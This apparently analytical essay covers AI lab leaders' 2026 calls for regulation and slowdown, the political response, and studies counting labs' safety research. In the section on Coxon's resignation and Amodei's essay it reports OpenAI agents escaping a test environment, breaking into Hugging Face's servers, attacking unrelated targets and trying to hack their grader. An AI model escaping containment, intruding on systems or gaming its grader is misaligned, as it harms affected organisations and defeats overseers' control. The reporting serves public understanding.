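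In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for binding regulation. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so an early law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic had therefore asked mainly for transparency, such as laws requiring labs to publish their safety procedures. He now thought the risks were "clearly here". His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown how much damage AI could do to computer security.

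He wanted the government to regulate the most powerful models as it regulates aircraft. An independent body would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. It would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. If a model failed, the government could block or reverse its release.

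Amodei wanted the law to limit this power to those four dangers and to protect companies from political favouritism. Anthropic's disputes with Sacks and the Pentagon gave it good reason to ask for that protection. He thought the most powerful systems might eventually need stricter rules, more like those for nuclear materials, but he did not want to "get ahead of ourselves".

Altman also published a detailed framework for regulating AI that summer, after Trump signed an executive order on the subject, according to Puresource News.

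### Coxon's resignation

Over the summer, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers, and other labs, including Anthropic, had similar but less severe incidents. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed an open letter. They asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" the development of AI.

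Early in September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years there. Announcing his resignation in a series of posts on X, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence. "Do not underestimate the power of this technology," he wrote, according to Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) noted that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks.

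Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger personally put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Two other safety researchers at Anthropic backed Coxon's account, and one called it "broadly accurate".

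More than 100 million people saw Coxon's posts within days. That was unusual, going by the figures Lichtenberg (2026) collected in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Leike's complaint about "shiny products" when he left OpenAI in 2024 got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's warning that "the world is in peril" when he left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 got about a million views in two days.

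Lichtenberg's first explanation is that Americans had turned against the AI industry for other reasons. Data centres were not yet a political issue when Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Public opinion turned against them in February and March 2026, according to polls. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought it was a bad idea to build data centres rapidly, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. The Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania had both moved to restrict data centres.

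The second explanation is what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others then hear it more often. A cascade can start for trivial reasons, such as which account shares a post first, and it can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Coxon's huge audience is therefore very weak evidence about whether he was right.

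Both explanations are plausible, but neither fully accounts for the difference. People who are angry about electricity bills do not necessarily fear extinction. AI agents had also broken into real companies' systems between Sharma's resignation and Coxon's, and when Coxon resigned, a senior researcher still at the lab publicly agreed with Coxon. The backlash against data centres grew over the same months, so it is impossible to tell from the timing which of these changes mattered most.

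### Amodei asks for a slowdown

On 11 September, Bloomberg reported that Altman had told OpenAI's staff the company was open to slowing down. Amodei published an essay the next day, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models."

Two things had changed Amodei's mind. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. He thought this had made progress drastically faster since about the start of the summer, and wrote that labs should pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

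The other was the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack into the program grading them. The damage was small because the agents were not very capable. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a stronger swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He asked every lab to act as if the incident had happened to it.

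His plan had three steps:

- Each leading lab would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same sort of access as its employees. They would check that the lab kept its safety promises, and would examine how it trained its models as well as the finished product. Anthropic committed itself to this step whatever other labs did.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support.
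- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

The third step is in some tension with his January essay, in which he had seen no way to persuade authoritarian countries to stop. But he was now asking for less. He used "pacing" to mean giving companies time to make their models safe and outsiders time to confirm it. He was not calling for a halt to training, so he did not agree to the pause Coxon wanted.

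Amodei also defended his earlier refusal to slow down. He wrote that a pause in 2023 would have "made little sense" because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment, in his view, would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He argued that researchers can learn much more from current models about what can go wrong, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. This is a reasonable answer to the 2023 pause letter, but it does not fully answer Soares, who thought that alignment research was already years behind. Researchers can work on the theory of a problem before they have a dangerous model to study.

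The essay came out only days after Coxon resigned. Coxon's posts probably influenced when Amodei published it more than what he thought, because he had been asking for stricter rules since June and Anthropic's co-founders had signed the July letter, which also discussed pacing. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the leaders of some other large AI companies had joined the call within two days of the essay.

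### OpenAI's pause and the Security Council

OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the company had recently paused training its most advanced models, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. OpenAI's representatives also told reporters that they had discussed pausing development with Anthropic, Google and others. A pause costs a lab money and delays its work, so it is better evidence of concern than a speech, though how much better depends on how long the pause lasted and what OpenAI did in the meantime.

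On 23 September Altman and Amodei addressed the United Nations Security Council. The third industry speaker was Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had broken into, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face execs to brief UNSC on AI dangers, capabilities*. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reported that they spoke amid warnings that AI could soon improve itself and slip beyond human control.

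*Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman told the council no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable. According to a Chinese account of the speech, 凤凰网's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼联合国演讲* (2026), he said the risk was too high whether people put it at 12%, 10%, 1% or 0.1%, and described two ways that AI could go badly wrong. People might lose control of the future because AI advanced too fast for them to keep up or intervene, or a few people, companies or countries might use it to impose their views on everyone else.

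He asked for international standards for assessing what the most advanced systems can do, how risky they are, how companies protect them and how people supervise them. He also said labs should not train a model without a very strong case that people could control it. He said OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again.

If OpenAI applied this rule strictly, it might have to stop its main project. Hubinger had just said that Anthropic had no plan for controlling superintelligence, and if OpenAI has none either, Altman's rule would forbid it from training a superintelligence. But a company that judges for itself whether its case is very strong can continue as long as it finds that case persuasive. OpenAI's 2018 Charter promise to help a careful rival had the same weakness.

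### The requests of 2023 and 2026

In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested licences and international inspections, mostly for future systems. By September 2026, Altman and Amodei wanted regulation of models that already existed or were in training, including their own, and independent testing before release. Altman had argued against heavy-handed prior approval in 2025, so this was his second change of position in three years.

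The leaders had also begun to make demands of their own labs, which the 2023 extinction statement had not done. Anthropic promised to let evaluators in, and OpenAI interrupted its training. In February 2023, OpenAI had said that labs might later need to take similar steps.

Altman may have asked for less enforcement than before. In 2023 he described an agency that could take away a company's licence, but at the UN he spoke mostly about standards, which a government can endorse without enforcing. Amodei moved the other way, from calling for transparency to calling for a government power to block a model.

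### Washington's answer

Senator Ted Cruz, who in 2025 had invited Altman to criticise prior approval, called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days of Coxon's posts. Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. A former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

On 14 September, Trump dismissed talk of a danger to humanity as a "HOAX" and said it was designed to help China. Sacks, who had made similar accusations against Anthropic in 2025, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that Trump said at the UN that the United States "rejects" global governance of AI.

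Yet on 29 September he signed an accord on AI safety with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the companies agreed to four layers of oversight, including internal controls, internal and external audits, and supervision by their boards. Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* pointed out that the accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reported that the signatories left open turning it into law.

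Amodei attended the meeting for Anthropic, and Greg Brockman represented OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*. The administration also adopted "Super Intelligence" as its name for AI in general, though researchers had used that term for machines far more capable than people.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the day's terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Only the last resembles what Altman and Amodei had asked for. They got audits, but no mandatory tests or government power to stop a release. On 24 October Axios reported, in *Washington's message to AI execs*, that officials wished executives would stop issuing warnings.

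Trump's tone did soften. In early November, according to Reuters, he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Later that month, Bloomberg reported him telling foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Amodei noted that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and that the accord had encouraged similar steps elsewhere. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

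Amodei also wrote that with the right choices people could make the risks "very small". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) found it frustrating that Amodei always opens with AI's great potential and asserts, without arguing for it, that things can turn out well. Amodei had opened his September essay the same way, before the accord, which suggests that his optimism was not a response to the White House's wish for it.

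### The dispute over motives

The companies said they were responding to danger, and the order of Amodei's requests supports this. He opposed a slowdown in January, asked for mandatory tests in June after Anthropic's own model alarmed him, and asked for a slower pace in September after another lab's agents attacked a real company. Hubinger, Coxon and many of the 1,100 people who signed the July letter did not run their companies' public relations, though employees who own shares have a financial interest in their employer's public image.

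The Associated Press suggested that money and politics might explain the warnings better. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to list their shares on the stock market and needed capital. The AP argued that they had used Coxon's resignation to present themselves as the industry's careful leaders. Futurism's *In Excelsis AI* had raised a similar suspicion in January, that AI leaders impress investors by frightening people. Warnings that a product is dangerously powerful also advertise its power. But investors could take a promise to slow down as a sign that some profits may arrive later, and a forecast of damage in the hundreds of billions could help anyone who later sues. The listings may have made caution more attractive, but they are a poor explanation for asking the government to block products.

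The midterm elections gave the companies another reason to speak. Data centres were unpopular, and Anthropic had promised in June to put substantial money behind its proposals for testing and for workers who lose their jobs. An election would be a good time to spend that money. The midterms might explain some of the timing in September, but Amodei's first long warning came more than nine months before the vote, and he was still pressing for a law in November.

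The suspicion that the labs wanted to write their own rules is more plausible. *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls* (Hallas, 2026) reported critics' warnings that the campaign would push aside American companies that favour open-source models. Amodei's June proposal shows why they might worry. A power to reverse releases would threaten those companies much more than Anthropic, because Anthropic can withdraw Claude if a regulator objects, but a company that has let people download its model cannot get every copy back. Amodei also argued that a coordinated slowdown would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That makes the plan easier for the leading companies to accept, partly because it would help preserve their lead.

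None of this shows the leaders were insincere. They can believe a danger is real and still prefer the solution that best suits their lab. Their motives are therefore a better reason to examine the details of their proposals than to dismiss their warnings.

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, had a different objection. "Once again we're talking about existential risk," she told the Associated Press, adding that people were giving less priority to existing dangers. Her example was military AI, which she said was "already used to kill people." She thought Silicon Valley was more comfortable discussing unproven threats than surveillance, warfare, hacking incidents or the environmental impact of data centres.

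Shoker is right that Altman can give a speech about losing control of the future without discussing what soldiers do with his models. Her objection fits Amodei less well, because he built his September essay around a hacking incident and had written at length in June about surveillance, autonomous weapons and unemployment. He did treat public hostility to data centres largely as an outlet for wider economic anxiety, which is the sort of deflection Shoker had in mind, but he also said AI companies should pay for any rise in electricity prices.

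Anthropic replied to the Associated Press that it had been calling for regulation for several years. It had, but by Amodei's own account it asked mostly for transparency until June 2026, so its record does not show that it had long wanted the government to have the power to stop a release. Bourgeois, speaking for OpenAI, said that people want to know that companies are developing AI safely, and that this "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves".

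What OpenAI did that autumn was mixed, since it fired three safety researchers but later signed agreements with outside assessors.

### Why a one-way story does not fit

Altman and Amodei said at least as much about catastrophe in 2026 as in 2023, and to a more powerful audience. They said less about it in between, as in Altman's Senate testimony of May 2025 and Amodei's reply to Sacks that October. The labs therefore did not move steadily from AGI safety to politics and product problems.

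The labs were still dealing with political neutrality and product concerns when their leaders returned to warnings of catastrophe. In October 2026 alone, Anthropic published new even-handedness scores, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, and eight states sued OpenAI over harm to users.

Most of this evidence concerns two companies. Google, Meta and xAI signed the accord, but their leaders published nothing as prominent as Amodei's essays. The warnings had become more specific. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote about a superintelligence that might arrive within ten years, while Amodei's main example in September 2026 was a break-in from two months earlier.

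## What do counts of words, posts and papers show?

A lab's best-known statements may not be typical of what it publishes. OpenAI's warnings about superintelligence made the news in 2023, but its website also carried many product announcements that few people remember. Researchers have tried to get a fuller picture by counting the words in OpenAI's articles, classifying the titles of three labs' posts and papers, and sorting companies' research by topic. These counts show very little sign that the labs dropped AGI safety in favour of product concerns, but they are also a poor way to distinguish between the two.

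### OpenAI's vocabulary

Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, collected 424 articles from the news and research sections of OpenAI's website, along with 30 research publications that mention ethics. The material runs from December 2015 to July 2025. They removed footnotes and acknowledgements, grouped related words into 75 concepts, and counted the mentions of each concept year by year. "Safe", "safety" and "safely", for example, all count as "safe". Their counts for the web articles include these:

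| Year | "Safe" | "Risk" | "Alignment" | "Alignment" per "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 121 | 19 | 5 | 0.04 |
| 2020 | 27 | 9 | 4 | 0.15 |
| 2021 | 24 | 12 | 4 | 0.17 |
| 2022 | 64 | 45 | 57 | 0.89 |
| 2023 | 384 | 203 | 37 | 0.10 |
| 2024 | 687 | 386 | 40 | 0.06 |
| 2025 (to July) | 322 | 199 | 18 | 0.06 |

In 2022 OpenAI used "alignment" 57 times and "safe" 64 times, a ratio of 0.89. The ratio fell to 0.10 in 2023 (37 to 384) and 0.06 in 2024 (40 to 687). Judging only by these years, OpenAI appears to have given up "alignment", the researchers' word, for "safe", the public's word, as soon as ChatGPT became popular.

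The earlier years undermine that conclusion. From 2015 to 2021 OpenAI used "alignment" 15 times and "safe" 231 times, a ratio of 0.06. From 2023 to July 2025 it used them 95 and 1,393 times, a ratio of 0.07. The ratio was almost the same before and after 2022, so 2022 was the exception. OpenAI published its alignment plan and its work on InstructGPT that year, and a few such posts could have supplied most of the 57 mentions of "alignment". OpenAI still used the word about 40 times a year in 2023 and 2024, compared with at most five times a year before 2022.

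The tenfold rise in uses of "safe" between 2022 and 2024 is harder to interpret, because OpenAI may have published more. Wilfley and colleagues do not give yearly totals of articles or words, but they released their code, so another researcher could work them out. The ratio of "alignment" to "safe" partly avoids this problem, because publishing twice as many articles of the same kind would double both counts and leave the ratio unchanged. But the ratio still depends on the kind of articles OpenAI published. For example, adding a paragraph on safety to every product launch would lower the ratio even if the company did as much alignment research as before.

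OpenAI's own article tags suggest that something like this happened. Its news section had two articles tagged "Safety" from 2022, 13 from 2023 and 10 from 2024. Mentions of "safe" rose by almost 80% between 2023 and 2024 even though fewer articles had the tag. The extra mentions probably came from longer articles or from articles that OpenAI filed under other subjects.

The 2025 figures cover only about seven months. At the same rate, "safe" would have had about 550 mentions over the full year and "alignment" about 30, so most of the apparent drop after 2024 comes from the shorter collection period.

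### What the words referred to

Counts can also mislead when a word changes meaning. OpenAI used "policy" 143 times in 2017 and 122 times in 2024, with far fewer mentions in between. In 2017 it was mostly writing about reinforcement learning, where a policy is the rule a program follows to choose its next action. By 2024, when it was lobbying governments across the world, it was writing about usage policies and proposals for governments. The totals alone would wrongly suggest that OpenAI was more concerned with public policy in 2017 than in 2024.

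The count for "safe" has a similar problem. Its peak of 121 mentions in 2019 coincided with Safety Gym, a set of virtual environments used to train programs, and every use of that name added to the count. Mentions of the Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI created in 2024, also added to it, so a sentence about who sat on the committee counts as much as one about preventing extinction.

Wilfley and colleagues therefore looked at phrases as well as single words. They found phrases such as "concrete safety problem" in OpenAI's first years, "safety bounty" and "safety incident" from 2020 to 2022, and "safety check" and "safety testing" by mid-2025. These phrases are better evidence about meaning than the totals, and they suggest that OpenAI came to write about safety less as a research problem and more as a company procedure. But a safety test can check whether a model helps build a biological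 weapon or whether it flatters lonely teenagers, so the phrases do not show that OpenAI turned from AGI to its products.

The term "alignment" is no more precise. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) points out that subfields share the term but differ in motives and scope. "Deliberative alignment", one of the phrases that became common in OpenAI's articles, is a method of training a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. The method makes a chatbot better at refusing the right requests, which helps OpenAI sell its current products, and OpenAI may also need something like it to control a much more capable system.

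OpenAI also changed the label on one of its most important statements about AGI. In 2023 it filed *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which treated the risks of AGI as existential, under "Safety & Alignment". When Wilfley and colleagues checked the site later, they found the post under "Safety" alone. They treat the change as a sign of how OpenAI presents its work. It may be one, but OpenAI may also have simply wanted fewer categories, and the new label does not alter the post's argument. The change matters more for counts that rely on these labels. OpenAI can relabel old articles at any time, so the number of safety articles from 2022 depends partly on when someone counts them.

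The researchers focused on ethics and found the word in only 16 of the 424 web articles. They conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety and "increasingly omits an ethics vocabulary". Their counts support only part of this conclusion. OpenAI mentioned ethics five times from 2015 to 2021 and 11 times from 2022 to July 2025, so the word was already rare in the earlier period, although it did become rarer relative to "safe". The article that used it most announced a new compliance officer and used it only to describe the officer's previous job at Uber. A post can also discuss unfair treatment of women or old people without using the word "ethics".

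Their comparison of audiences is more convincing. Some form of the word appeared in 17.2% of the 180 research publications they reviewed, more than four times the rate in the web articles. Two of the three publications that used it most had co-authors from outside OpenAI. In 2023 Altman stressed child safety to senators and extinction to other readers. OpenAI's choice between "ethics" and "safety" also seems to have depended on the audience.

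### Titles from three labs

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a blog post from January 2026, compares OpenAI with Anthropic and DeepMind. It covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 from Anthropic's since 2021, and a list of 233 DeepMind papers that starts in 2023. The author used a Gemini model to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The author counted a title as safety research if the probability for safety was above 50%, then fitted a curve to safety's share of each company's research over time.

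The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. This is nearly the opposite of what the labs' reputations would suggest, since several of OpenAI's safety researchers had left for Anthropic. The author concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company was mostly left over from 2023, and that a newcomer might rank OpenAI and Anthropic equally based on their current output.

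The sample is small for such broad conclusions. OpenAI's 59 posts over ten years average about six a year, so a single post can move a year's share by 17 percentage points. The author warned that OpenAI seemed to set a higher bar for a blog post than Anthropic did, and that a paper on DeepMind's list was not equivalent to a post on a company's front page. Wilfley and colleagues found seven times as many articles on OpenAI's website over nearly the same period.

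Anthropic's decline may not be real. Readers pointed out that the collection left out a separate website where Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research. One of them used Claude to list 15 pieces that had appeared only there, including a report on tests that Anthropic and OpenAI ran on each other's models. An omission of this size could reverse the trend. In a hypothetical case where the main site carried 40 posts in two years and 16 of them (40%) were about safety, adding 15 posts from the alignment site would raise the share to 31 out of 55, or 56%. The author accepted the criticism and said that a second version would have to include the site.

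Even when a count covers the right websites, safety's share of published work can be misleading. DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific research that has nothing to do with its Gemini models, which makes its safety share look small. All three labs also have good reason to keep their best work on capabilities secret. If a lab wrote ten safety papers and ten capabilities papers every year but began withholding half of the capabilities papers, its safety share would rise from 50% to 67% with no change in its research. Such secrecy could explain some of the rise in OpenAI's share.

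The author had a similar explanation for Anthropic. Its safety research may have continued as before while the people behind products such as Claude Code, its programming tool, began to post more. If so, the added product posts would have lowered safety's share of the total. A person who read only the company's main site would still notice that safety took up a smaller share of it.

### Research before and after release

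*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger sample. It covered 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. The researchers used a keyword search and then an OpenAI model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, and had the model put each one into one of eight categories. They split the credit for joint papers by author, so a paper with four authors, two of them from OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

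By this measure, about 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities' were about safety and reliability. The companies gave less attention to ethics and bias, leaving most of that work to academics, and concentrated increasingly on alignment and on testing, which they mostly do before releasing a model. Strauss and colleagues think this is dangerous because a model can behave differently once millions of people use it and other companies build products on it.

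They then searched titles and abstracts for words related to eight areas where models already in use could do serious harm. The counts below are adjusted for shared authorship.

| Area | Companies' papers | Universities' papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, such as invented facts and coding errors | 24 | 28 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 |
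| Behaviour, such as flattery and persuasion | 6 | 16 |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 |

Together, these areas made up 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI and 6% of the universities'. Accuracy was the only large area in which the companies published nearly as much as the universities, perhaps because customers complain about mistakes.

In more than five years, five of the world's richest technology companies published about six papers on behaviour, a category that includes flattery, persuasion, addiction and reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the task was meant to achieve). None dealt with addiction or with people forming relationships with chatbots. The data end in March 2025, a month before OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o.

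Strauss and colleagues found that the labs' papers about products in use remained rare through early 2025, while work on models before release grew. Such papers should have multiplied if product concerns had taken over the labs' research, so this is the best evidence in any of the counts that those concerns did not displace everything else.

The number of papers is weaker evidence that the labs kept working on AGI safety, because research before release can also serve a product. Strauss and colleagues defined alignment to include making systems "functional, helpful, and harmless" as well as studying models that deceive people or seek power. InstructGPT would easily fit that definition, and customers preferred it to the model it replaced. The researchers suggest that both commercial incentives and a philosophy of existential risk shaped what the companies studied. Much of the companies' alignment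 research was product development to the extent that commercial incentives drove it, and AGI safety to the extent that the philosophy did, but a count of papers can't distinguish the two.

The total also depends heavily on the definition of safety. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, covers only research meant to make large-scale misuse or accidents unlikely. It lists 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. Strauss and colleagues reused some of the same data but counted 383 company papers before adjusting for shared authorship. They covered two more companies and a longer period, so the totals are not directly comparable, but their wider definition probably accounts for some of the difference.

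The 4% figure could also mislead because it is a share of all the companies' papers on generative AI, including those about making models more capable. Only about 16% of those papers were about safety and reliability. The keywords were also crude. The medical search used words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it would miss a paper on wrong drug doses that contained none of them. The finance search counted any paper that mentioned finance, although only 18% of those papers were about safety.

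A more serious problem is that the companies do much of their product work without writing a research paper. Strauss and colleagues left out product announcements and system cards, where a lab is most likely to explain how it protects users. Companies also learn a great deal from private records of how people use their chatbots. OpenAI's trial of the flattering update on a small share of its users was research on a product in use, but would not have appeared in a database of papers if the update had gone well. Strauss and colleagues want companies to open their usage records to outsiders, so they have a stake in showing that the published work is inadequate, though their point about access is sound.

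Strauss and colleagues also compared how often other papers cited each institution's work, but a single paper can greatly change these totals. Their data appear to lack the main InstructGPT paper, which had about 13,000 citations and would have raised OpenAI's total for generative AI research, 17,709, by nearly three-quarters. Citations are a reasonable measure of a lab's influence on other researchers, but a poor guide to what most of its staff work on.

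The companies may also be publishing less. Google DeepMind's output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues cite a report that the company was holding back research to protect its competitive position. If a lab holds back commercially valuable work first, its published papers will make it look more devoted to safety than it is.

### Shares and amounts in the wider field

Studies of the whole field also show little sign of a move away from catastrophic risk. *Brainrot* (2026) reviews the safety priorities behind seven families of models, including GPT, Gemini and Claude. It finds that discrimination and hate speech were among the developers' main concerns from the beginning, while cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons gained attention in the last two years. Addiction and the loss of skills through relying on AI received very little attention.

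In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Safety's share of accepted papers grew from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking the share for ethics. They argue that the field has turned from harms that people, especially Black people, already suffer towards speculative threats to everyone. Yudkowsky's circle had almost the opposite complaint, that everyday concerns had taken over the word "safety".

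Silva and Oduro found that 78% of ethics papers referred to direct harms to society, but only 11% of safety papers did. Part of that gap comes from how the papers were labeled. Each paper could have only one main label. The ethics label covered harms to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, while the safety label covered misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. A paper mainly about discrimination would therefore usually count as ethics, no matter how dangerous the discrimination was.

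A topic's share of papers can fall sharply even when researchers haven't abandoned it. In the same data, agent foundations, the theory of how an ideal decision-maker would reason, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. Soares's institute was known for this kind of work. The number of papers on it stayed about the same, at about six of roughly 35 in 2020 and about eight of roughly 1,290 in 2025. Its share fell because work on chatbots grew enormously.

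The labs' statements could have followed the same pattern. If five of a lab's ten posts in 2021 warned about AGI, and ten of its hundred posts in 2024 did, the number of warnings would have doubled while their share of posts fell from 50% to 10%. A regular reader could fairly say that the lab's emphasis had moved, even though the lab was saying more about AGI than ever.

### What each count can establish

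The flattering version of GPT-4o is a useful test of the three main studies because it was both a faulty product and an alignment failure. OpenAI published two posts about it during the period that Wilfley and colleagues covered. If their collection included those posts, each use of "safety" in them counted the same as one in a post about biological weapons. A classifier given only the title *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* could reasonably have labeled the post as either safety research or product news. If labeled as safety research, the post would have counted the same as a paper on controlling superintelligence.

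Strauss and colleagues stopped collecting data a month before the update, but their dataset included earlier research on sycophancy. In one study, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one. Strauss's team explicitly included sycophancy in its definition of research on products in use, but its classifier put several papers on sycophancy and persuasion under alignment and other headings. Those papers fit more than one category, but each could have only one label.

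The OpenAI word count shows that the company wrote about safety and risk far more often after ChatGPT than before, but not which dangers it meant or whether these subjects took up a larger share of its writing. The classification of titles can give a rough idea of what a visitor to a lab's blog would have seen, but its sample is too small and incomplete to rank the labs. The firmest result comes from the study of papers, which found that before April 2025 companies published little research on several serious risks of products in use. The study doesn't cover their private research or anything they did after the lawsuits over teenagers and delusions began.

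None of the three counts can be used to test the claim about politics. The yearly table for OpenAI has no entry for political bias, and the classification of titles had no category for it. Strauss and colleagues had a category for ethics and bias, but they defined it mainly in terms of marginalised groups and structural inequality, so a study of whether ChatGPT treats Republicans and Democrats alike would fit it poorly. The counts also stop in 2025, before Altman and Amodei began warning of catastrophe again.

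A better count would use a random sample of each lab's posts from every year. People would read each post in full and record how much of it dealt with AGI, products in use and political neutrality. They would need to allow more than one label per post. OpenAI's post of 16 February 2023 discussed the slant of ChatGPT's answers, its tendency to make things up and the company's plans for AGI, so a single label would leave out most of its content.

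## Does public attention decide which risks the field works on?

OpenAI used the words "safe" and "risk" far more often after ChatGPT's release, but word counts don't show why. One possible reason is that many more people were paying attention to AI, so the labs talked about whatever worried the public. If so, public worries should have changed before the labs' emphasis did. That happened with political bias in 2023, but in September 2026 lab leaders warned of catastrophe before pollsters asked the public about it.

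### Two theories of attention

In 1972 the communication scholars Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw argued that the news has more influence over which issues people think about than over what they think of them. They called this agenda-setting. A run of stories about burglary, for example, may convince readers that crime is a serious problem without changing their views on prison sentences. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) describe later evidence for and against the theory. Some American researchers argued that people now choose channels that suit their existing views, which leaves the traditional media little power to set a national agenda. In Sweden, however, people came to see an issue as more important when the news covered it more. Applied to AI, the theory predicts that users and officials will ask labs about the risks that get the most coverage.

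The other theory, the "issue-attention cycle" from Downs's *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), concerns how long attention lasts. The cycle has five stages. At first, few people notice a problem. Then the public discovers it with alarm and is enthusiastic about solving it, until people realise what they would have to give up to do so. Interest gradually declines, and by the last stage most people have moved on. If AI followed this cycle, the alarm of 2023 would fade once people saw what they would have to give up to slow down.

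Peters and Hogwood's *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested a version of this idea on 2,071 changes to American government organisations between 1933 and 1982. Governments were most active in creating, replacing and closing organisations during a peak of public concern or just after it. Activity then fell, but not to its old level. In five policy areas, it was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before. A new agency has staff and a budget, so it can outlast the public concern that led to its creation.

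The years from 2023 to 2025 fit this pattern fairly well. Altman signed the extinction statement in May 2023, and two years later he told senators how much a heavy approval process would hurt America. The American AI Safety Institute survived with a new name and narrower aims, which Peters and Hogwood would call a "succession". But Downs's cycle doesn't explain why warnings of extinction returned in September 2026 rather than a year earlier or later.

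### What the news covered

In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) compared news from the six months before ChatGPT's release with news from the six months after. They collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and The Times of India. Software labelled the 49,120 sentences about AI with "frames", the types of situation that words bring to mind. For example, in a sentence about artists who warn against AI images, the word "warn" evokes the warning frame, with the artists as speakers and the images as the topic.

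Frames related to danger rose from 1.76% of all frames to 2.19%, and the share of articles with at least one rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. The researchers had two people read 400 sentences that contained such frames. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones. In the others, it was neutral or helped prevent harm.

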